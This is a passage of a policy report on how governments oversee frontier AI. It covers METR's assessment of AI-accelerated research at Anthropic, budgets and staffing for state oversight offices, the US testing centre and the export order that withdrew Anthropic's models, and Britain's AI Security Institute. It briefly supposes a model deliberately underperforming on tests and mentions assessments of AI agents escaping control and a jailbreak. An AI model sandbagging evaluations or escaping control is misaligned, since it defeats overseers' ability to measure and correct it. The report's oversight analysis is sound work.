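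In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

The assessment METR published on 5 November went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and they conducted about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and data on how staff used AI. They also had the dates when models became available to most employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,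 Brinsa (2026) considers these dates some of the most useful information in the assessment because they place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

The review had gaps. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. California's SB 27 would require developers to publish that split.

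### How fast was Anthropic's research moving?

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate had been near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index Epoch AI designed to combine scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other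 developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

An official who read only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would think the acceleration was beyond doubt. Seeing the 1.1 as well would make them less sure, and they would want to know what other evidence had convinced METR. Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.

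METR then had to work out what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it called this very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

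In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate was right, the company was not necessarily moving 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

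### The August report

In August, Anthropic had told the public that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR could read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below a factor of two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

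METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator showed a speed-up of 1.97. The public description, "less than two", was arguably accurate, but it suggested a comfortable distance from the threshold when there was almost none. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

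Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allowed this.

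### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to say when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

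Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is serious, because if the evidence shows how to do AI research faster, publishing it could speed up what METR was worried about. Publishing it would also cost Anthropic money, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision. METR did not endorse the reasoning, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

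Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. A company can probably describe its safeguards without helping a rival much, whereas the speed of its research is central to its business.

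### Skill and access

Several able people tried to estimate from outside the company how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, and assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagreed. The inference fails if the new code is longer or worse than the old, and nobody outside Anthropic could inspect the code to check.

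After METR's assessment came out, Cotra worked backwards from the speed-up in progress to the increase in research labour it would require. Overall progress depends on training compute and better methods, so if better methods alone have doubled it, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra then allowed for good ideas getting harder to find and arrived at roughly tenfold, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. If labour counted for twice as much as computing power, the increase required before that allowance would be about three to five times instead of four to nine. Anthropic may have data that could narrow the estimate, but Cotra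 had no access to it.

Skilled outsiders also disagreed about whether anything had changed. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models ruled out a steady pace with a single jump at the Mythos model, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial one. They were as well qualified as anyone to judge, and they changed their minds after getting access to information about the unreleased models.

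Some claims cannot be judged from outside the company. When an earlier model, Mythos Preview, showed a sudden jump in capabilities, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved. The newsletter post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence and also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

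An office of lawyers and administrators given everything METR saw would have noticed that "not yet by a factor of 2" in public was hard to reconcile with "plausible we do exceed this factor" in private. That discrepancy is important, and noticing it takes no technical knowledge. But they could not have calculated the 1.97 or known that a different assumption about task difficulty could turn 1.9 into 1.1. They might well have believed the staff polls. In the February report, they could have found the missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no" if they had the raw responses, but they would probably have accepted the survey itself.

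So people with access but no skill find contradictions, while skilled people without access produce careful estimates that rest on guesses. When Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

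An evaluator invited by a company also has weaker access than one with a legal right to it. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, and Anthropic was free to drop the check on its computing power. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on that check, and could have kept the trade secrets confidential while telling the public whether they supported the conclusion. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no such right. The work is slow even for invited experts. METR's staff spent about 27 person-weeks on essentially one question about one company.

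### Checking the process instead of the science

A regulator might leave the science to the companies and check their conduct, much as a tax inspector can catch a restaurant hiding its income without knowing how to cook. The regulator would check whether the company ran every test it promised in its framework, whether it wrote down the threshold before it saw the score, whether the public version of a report matches the private one, and whether the totals add up. *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 leans toward this approach because companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

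Events in 2026 support this argument. The mismatch between Anthropic's two versions of the August report concerned candour, and the miscounted survey response was an arithmetic error. In August the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. An inspector who checked every month that the filters were switched on might have found the gap much sooner, without knowing any biology.

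Process checks are also harder to dispute than an official's opinion about elicitation, which a company can contest for months. If a company promised six tests and ran five, it can't easily deny that. Officials who make only such checks have less room to favour or punish a company.

Yet the hypothetical company with 20 attempts would have passed all of them. It ran the test it had promised, counted correctly and told the truth. But its test was too small, and most of the model's failures were refusals. An inspector who doesn't understand testing would have no reason to ask about either. This failure may become more common as tests saturate, because a company can keep running the test it promised long after the results have stopped being informative.

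A company's honesty doesn't help a regulator when the company is mistaken, as it would be if a model had deliberately underperformed. Honesty also can't settle a disagreement like the one over Anthropic's threshold, where the company and METR looked at much the same evidence but placed the threshold differently. Officials who must decide within hours whether to shut a model down may have no finished process to inspect.

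A regulator could write some of the science into its process. For example, it could require a company to run at least 29 attempts on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. That rule would have caught the first report, and a clerk could enforce it. But only a specialist could choose the number of attempts and notice when models have changed so much that the rule no longer helps.

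## How many specialists does an oversight body need, and can it hire them?

The number of specialists an oversight body needs depends mostly on how much of the developers' work it has to check. Two or three people can receive reports and chase missing ones. Checking whether the developers' conclusions are right takes perhaps 20 people, including scientists and engineers whom AI companies can pay several times what the oversight body can. California's 2026–27 budget proposals for SB 53 included 11 positions across three agencies, eight of them in the Department of Justice.

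### Roles and workload

A full review of frontier models requires at least six kinds of staff. The numbers in this table are for a hypothetical state office that can question developers and test their models.

| Role | Main duty | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning evaluators | Check how developers tested their models, and rerun some of the tests | 6 |
| Security engineers | Judge how well developers protect model weights, and reconstruct hacks and escapes | 3 |
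| Biology and chemistry specialists | Judge whether a harmless exercise is a fair stand-in for weapons work | 3 |
| Incident analysts | Sort incoming reports, ask follow-up questions and look for patterns across companies | 3 |
| Lawyers | Write rules, protect confidential material and prepare cases | 3 |
| Auditors | Check that developers did what their frameworks promised | 2 |

The evaluators are the largest group because their work takes longest. Suppose a state must assess each of six large developers for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. That makes 24 questions. At the 27 person-weeks METR needed for its question about Anthropic, answering all of them every year would take 648 person-weeks, or about 14 evaluators working 45 weeks each. If the office instead chose eight of the 24 each year, without telling companies in advance which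 ones, it would need about five evaluators. A sixth could help with incidents.

This is only a rough guide. A new office would be slower at first because METR already knew Anthropic well, but a model that is nowhere near a threshold would take much less than 27 weeks to review. Reading summaries also takes far less time than checking them. If six developers filed quarterly, one person could read all 24 summaries in 72 days a year, at three days each.

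Small teams are also fragile. If the three scientists are two biologists and a chemist, the office loses all its knowledge of chemical weapons when the chemist resigns. Three incident analysts also could not staff a desk day and night, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four full-time people, even before allowing for holidays. California's emergency office already runs a warning centre around the clock, so an AI team there would need only a specialist on call.

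### What California planned to spend

In August 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight positions for SB 53, at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The positions were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the department's Consumer Protection Section, and the money also covered outside consultants. At that stage, the bill sent incident reports and audit summaries to the Attorney General.

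Legislators later moved the incident reports to the emergency office and dropped the audits, but the department's request hardly changed. The Governor's 2026–27 budget proposed eight positions for the department, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million after that, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

The budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the emergency office. Earlier estimates had left the office out because the amendments came so late. According to the agenda, the money would pay for channels through which developers and the public can report incidents and developers can file risk summaries. The agenda does not mention evaluating the reports or summaries. By comparison, the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations.

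The proposed funding also started late. California's budget year began on 1 July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect and about two weeks before Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked.

California's Department of Technology asked for one IT manager, plus $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants. The work includes reviewing the law's definitions every year, assessing the risks that frontier models pose to California, and keeping up with federal and international standards, according to an April agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026). The manager would also be the main contact for three other parts of the state government. The $360,000 is a one-time sum, so from the second year most of this work could fall to one person.

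None of these descriptions mentions a machine-learning evaluator, a biologist or a chemist. Consultants could supply some of that knowledge.

Staffing estimates are available for two other California bills from 2025. SB 69 would require the Department of Justice to build expertise in AI, including the automated systems that make decisions about people. The department expected to need 28 positions across its public rights, criminal law, legal counsel and operations divisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). SB 833 concerns the state's own use of AI in critical infrastructure such as dams and power supplies. The estimates in the same committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) include six positions in the emergency office and three in the Department of Technology.

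| Estimate | Positions | Yearly cost after the first year | Cost per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Department of Justice (2025 estimate) | 8 | $2.0 million | $250,000 |
| SB 53, Department of Justice (2026 budget proposal) | 8 | $2.1 million | $263,000 |
| SB 53, emergency office | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| SB 69, Department of Justice | 28 | $7.0 million | $250,000 |
| SB 833, emergency office | 6 | $2.6 million | $433,000 |
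| SB 833, Department of Technology | 3 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |

The cost per position is higher than the salary because the totals include benefits and, in several cases, consultants or equipment. The emergency office's SB 833 estimate is $4.6 million in the first year, or about $767,000 per position. It is high partly because it includes software, tools for monitoring AI security, and private training to keep staff up to date. A frontier-model office would need similar tools and training, so its technical staff would probably cost closer to $433,000 each than $250,000.

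At those rates, the 12 evaluators, engineers and scientists in the hypothetical office would cost $5.2 million a year, and the other eight staff would cost $2 million. The total of $7.2 million is more than twice the roughly $2.7 million that the proposed budget gave the Department of Justice and the emergency office for SB 53. A budget of $2 million would pay for eight lawyers and analysts or four technical specialists.

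A regulator with wider powers would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that Oldham's commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, including investigations, audits and rulemaking. At $433,000 per position, $30 million would pay for about 69 people. *SB 1047* did not specify a budget or head count for the Frontier Model Division.

### Competing with AI companies on pay

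Most US federal civil servants are on the General Schedule, a pay scale capped at $197,200 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than seven times as much. The average exaggerates what a typical employee gets, since a few people receive very large awards, and shares in a private company are harder to spend than a salary. Even so, no government is going to close that gap by raising salaries. If California gave an employee the whole $309,000 it planned to spend on each SB 53 position in the emergency office, the employee would still get only about a fifth of OpenAI's average stock award.

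An office of 20, though, needs only about a dozen technical people who are willing to work for a government salary. For a university researcher, a senior government salary may be a raise. Some engineers leave AI companies because they are worried about safety. Others have made enough from their shares to afford a pay cut, although they may have to sell those shares first under conflict-of-interest rules.

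A special pay scale reduces the pay cut that specialists take to work for government. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 by adding an allowance to the usual civil service salary. This is still far below what a leading developer pays, but it may be enough for someone who wants the work and has household bills to cover. It can be politically awkward, because a young engineer may earn more than the official in charge of the department.

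New York's new AI oversight office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September 2026, weeks before developers had to start registering and a little over three months before enforcement begins. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That experience suits an office that has to write rules quickly, but Gilman will need colleagues who can test models.

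The Attorney General's new AI unit is also led by a lawyer, Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations across the office. It will also deal with privacy, online scams, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, and AI-generated intimate images, so any evaluator it hires will have a lot of work besides frontier models.

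Other states are short of staff too. StateScoop cites a November survey of state technology officials in which 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 percent said they had no dedicated AI budget. The survey mostly covered how states manage their own use of AI, which usually takes less specialized staff than testing a frontier model.

### The federal hiring drive

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered an "AI talent surge" across the US government. Agencies recruited people through faster procedures and fixed-term programmes such as the US Digital Service, a team of technologists who served for up to four years. A year later the White House said that agencies had hired more than 250 AI practitioners. Most went to help agencies use AI, so the surge is weak evidence of how easily a regulator could recruit people to test frontier models, but it does show that a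 good number of specialists will work for government pay.

The government found it harder to keep these specialists than to hire them. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. The administration then dismissed thousands of probationary employees across the government. Recent recruits were especially at risk because new federal employees have the weakest job protection. In February, 21 of the Digital Service's technologists resigned together in protest, and on 1 March the government closed 18F, another in-house technology team. These teams also employed many people who didn't work on AI, so we can't infer from their losses how many of the 250 left.

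By December 2025 the same administration was recruiting again and had announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, on two-year terms. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) still called for the government to rebuild its expertise.

Fixed terms suit people who want to return to research or industry, but they use up a lot of staff time in training. If a newcomer needs six months to become useful, an office on two-year terms spends a quarter of its staff time learning the job. With four-year terms, this falls to an eighth. Permanent posts would reduce it further, but a specialist who never leaves may know less and less about how the companies work.

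### Borrowing people

Fellowships can create a post quickly. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no member of the US House of Representatives appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised a fellowship to fill that gap in his office. Technical knowledge in Congress mostly comes from committee staff, and the majority party hires most of them, so Congress can lose much of that knowledge after an election. A regulator could use fellowships to bring in young researchers, but a one-year fellow shouldn't be the only person who understands a developer's tests.

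In a secondment, an outside employer temporarily lends a specialist to the government. von Knebel describes a Canadian programme that aims to place 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in the public service, and a Singaporean one that also sends civil servants to work in private companies. These schemes build expertise, but an engineer on loan from an AI developer could not fairly review that company's reports, and its rivals would object to the engineer reading their confidential ones. Borrowing from universities, cybersecurity companies and other governments would be safer. Sending the regulator's own staff out to learn would also help, especially if they went to an independent evaluator.

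University partnerships could give the office access to biologists and chemists it needs for only a few weeks a year. Von Knebel thinks academic partners can be more independent than industry, but warns that some depend on industry funding and that a regulator may come to depend on its partner's facilities. California's SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, at the University of California if possible. If the state builds it, researchers could run tests there without asking a developer for computing power.

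Agencies can bring in consultants faster than other specialists, so they turn to them when deadlines are tight. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, the Government Operations Agency expected to rely on contract workers to plan CalCompute because the bill left so little time. The SB 69 estimate budgets for consultants to train the state's AI staff as well as advise them. Without that training, the state would lose the consultants' knowledge when their contracts ended. A consultant who knows frontier models well may also work for a developer, so the office would have to ask about other clients before sharing a confidential report.

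Ordinary state recruitment is slow by comparison. In an unrelated request for a five-person procurement team, California's Department of Technology expected to finish its recruitment plan in July 2026, fill the jobs by January 2027 and reach full capacity in April. That schedule allows nine months from finished plan to full capacity, even though procurement skills are much easier to find than those of AI specialists.

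### Can AI tools make up for a small staff?

An AI model can compare a long safety framework with last year's version, list every test the company promised and check which ones appear in the published results. This is much of what auditors and incident analysts do, and a tool that does it in minutes would let a few people cover many more reports.

AI could also help with technical work. Suppose a developer hands over 300 test transcripts and a specialist needs half an hour to read each one, or 150 hours in all. If an AI model first flags 40 in which the tested model seems to have refused the task, the specialist can read those and a random 30 of the other 260 in 35 hours.

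Saving this time makes the result less certain. If the specialist finds no refusals among the 30, the AI model could still plausibly have missed about 23 in the 260. The office needs someone who can work out whether that matters, which depends on how close the developer's score was to its threshold.

AI help also gets expensive when people use it as heavily as developers do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000. The $618,000 proposed for the emergency office's two positions would cover that much AI for one person, with $18,000 left for both salaries. Giving it to all six evaluators in the hypothetical office would cost $3.6 million, adding 50% to the cost of the staff.

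A regulator wouldn't normally need so much, because it doesn't train models. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices to use its own models. Summarizing reports costs very little, but thoroughly eliciting a model's capabilities could quickly use up a small office's computing budget. A law could require developers to let the regulator test their models for free, as companies already do for METR.

An oversight office will find it harder to stay independent when it uses AI, because the companies it oversees make the strongest models. If officials paste one developer's confidential report into another developer's chatbot, they may expose its secrets to a rival. If they use the developer's own model, they are relying on a company's product to review that company's work. The office could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, which would protect the reports but probably give weaker help.

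Developers have the same tools, and often better ones that they haven't released. A company could use them to produce a thousand pages of supporting analysis in an afternoon, and regulators who use an AI model to summarize it may not learn which test the company left out.

A good AI model would still have helped a team like the four lawyers who misread the hacking test. It could have told them that one attempt per task was too few. But the company's engineer would have disagreed and given reasons, and the lawyers would have had to decide which of the two to believe.

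## How have the national testing bodies fared in the United States, Britain and the European Union?

Britain has the best-funded government body for testing frontier models, but it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The European Union can demand access and fine a company that refuses, although it gained that power only in August 2026. The United States has most of the leading developers and a small testing centre without a permanent director. Yet the US government has taken the most drastic action of the three. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic says the government gave no details of the danger.

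### The American testing centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains the country's measurement standards. The institute had no statute of its own, so a later administration could rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

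The centre cannot make a developer hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to their models before release. They have reasons to keep cooperating, since a government test places little burden on them and may reassure customers, but they could stop.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the $433,000 per position that California estimated for technical posts in its emergency office, $10 million would pay for 23 specialists, with nothing left for managers or the computing power that thorough elicitation needs. The centre also has to help write technical standards and keep up with Chinese as well as American developers.

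The American testing body has struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned without public explanation in July, after three months in the job (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. A good technical team can manage without a director for a while, but somebody has to negotiate access with the companies and defend findings that powerful people dislike. An acting director with another full-time job has little time for either. Whatever the reason for the April firing, it also showed the staff that their director could be removed within days.

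The centre used to publish some of its results. In September 2025, for example, it reported finding models from the Chinese company DeepSeek much easier to hijack than leading American ones. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the reports had suddenly stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might want a credible federal tester because it would make the developer's products easier to trust or strengthen the case for overriding state laws.

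The silence makes the centre hard to judge. Outsiders cannot see whether its mistakes favour anyone, or help a small team to catch them.

### Closer to the President

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

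There is a reasonable case for the move, since test results are of little use if nobody with authority reads them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. Supporters also expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, though the Associated Press reported in November that its allocation was still $10 million.

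Critics fear that the White House will politicize findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften them to please the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes such interference harder to detect, because no public rule specifies who may read a draft or ask for changes.

The move also mixes two jobs. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology. Suppose the centre finds that a new American model gives dangerous help with hacking, a month before a Chinese rival is due to appear. The President might allow the release anyway, and he could even be right to do so. But the finding and the decision should be in separate documents. If the same small group handles both, its members will be tempted to describe the model as safe when they mean that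 the risk is worth taking.

As a simple safeguard, the centre could send its findings to Congress, classified where necessary, before the White House acts on them. The President would still make the final decision, and legislators could see whether it followed the evidence.

### The unpublished framework for new models

In early June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in the framework, but the administration has not published the framework's text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information,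 according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

Two legal commentators read the order in nearly opposite ways. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and answers comments. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it lays the groundwork for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. A statute that required the review and published its criteria would largely satisfy both of them.

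A month is also a short time for a small centre. At METR's pace of 27 person-weeks per question, answering four hard questions about a new model within a month would take about 25 people working full-time, slightly more than the 23 specialists that $10 million might pay for. Two developers releasing models in the same month would overwhelm them. Most reviews are easier than METR's was, especially if the testers can reuse last month's exercises, and the intelligence agencies may lend people. Still, a centre this size has to skip some questions, and outsiders can't tell how it chooses them without the framework.

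Government review has also become less voluntary than the order suggests. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

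### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, which Lutnick signed, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models.

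Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. Lawfare called the practical effect a "global kill switch" and thought the government had at least a plausible legal basis in its export regulations. This was a new use of those regulations, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had stretched rules on transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

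Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the government's reasons for the order. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the restrictions that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

A jailbreak alone doesn't justify a recall, because testers find them in almost every model. A competent reviewer would ask how much dangerous ability this one unlocked, whether it worked on many subjects or only a few, and how quickly the company could block it, and would also try it on rival models. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new frontier releases, according to LBC (2026). The company had an obvious interest in making that claim, but a tester with access to three rival models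 could have begun checking it the same day. Neither CAISI nor any other government body has published results from such a check.

The remedy was also a poor fit for the supposed danger. If anyone could use the jailbreak, so could American criminals, but the letter restricted only foreigners. It also cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have helped fix the flaw. The restriction makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments, or if export law was the only tool they could use that quickly.

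The administration relented within three weeks. It first let Anthropic release the models to some trusted partners, and access returned more widely on 1 July. The company may have fixed a real flaw, the dispute may have been the "misunderstanding" that Anthropic alleged, or the administration may have been trying to put pressure on a company with which it had already quarrelled. According to Lawfare, the government had earlier made a legally dubious attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Without the technical finding, outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

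Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism of the order from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should have the power to stop a release but, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, it wanted officials to use that power through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would have required a written finding, which a judge or a congressional committee could have checked even if it had stayed secret.

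### Britain's testers

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, some months after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

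Britain has done better at hiring than sceptics of government capacity might expect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its AI Security Institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Other governments' institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free software for running capability evaluations. Sharing a tool makes their results easier to compare, because teams that run the same test in the same way should get similar scores.

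The institute's work has reached people outside the field. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, British ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger of AI-assisted hacking. Their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* also reports the institute's finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The British government had therefore told the public what its testers found in the first Mythos model, and what companies should do about it, two months before the US government restricted later Mythos and Fable models without giving details.

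In October the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. The following month its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and warned that capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them. They stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

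Burnham, the Prime Minister, received the letter on 29 November and read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. He also set out four principles, according to the transcript that committee member Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. One is that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Burnham said this change of position had come from the institute, other leaders and conversations with the leading developers.

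This is good evidence for the American argument that closeness to the head of government brings influence. British testers are also close to their head of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the institute's new vice-chair would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. But Burnham published the letter on the day he quoted it, so anyone could compare what the experts wrote with what the Prime Minister did about it.

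The institute has been less open with Parliament. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The delay is a minor failing, but a body not established by statute has few formal duties to account for itself, and committee hearings are one of the main ways legislators can check whether it is doing its job.

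### Seventeen days without new models

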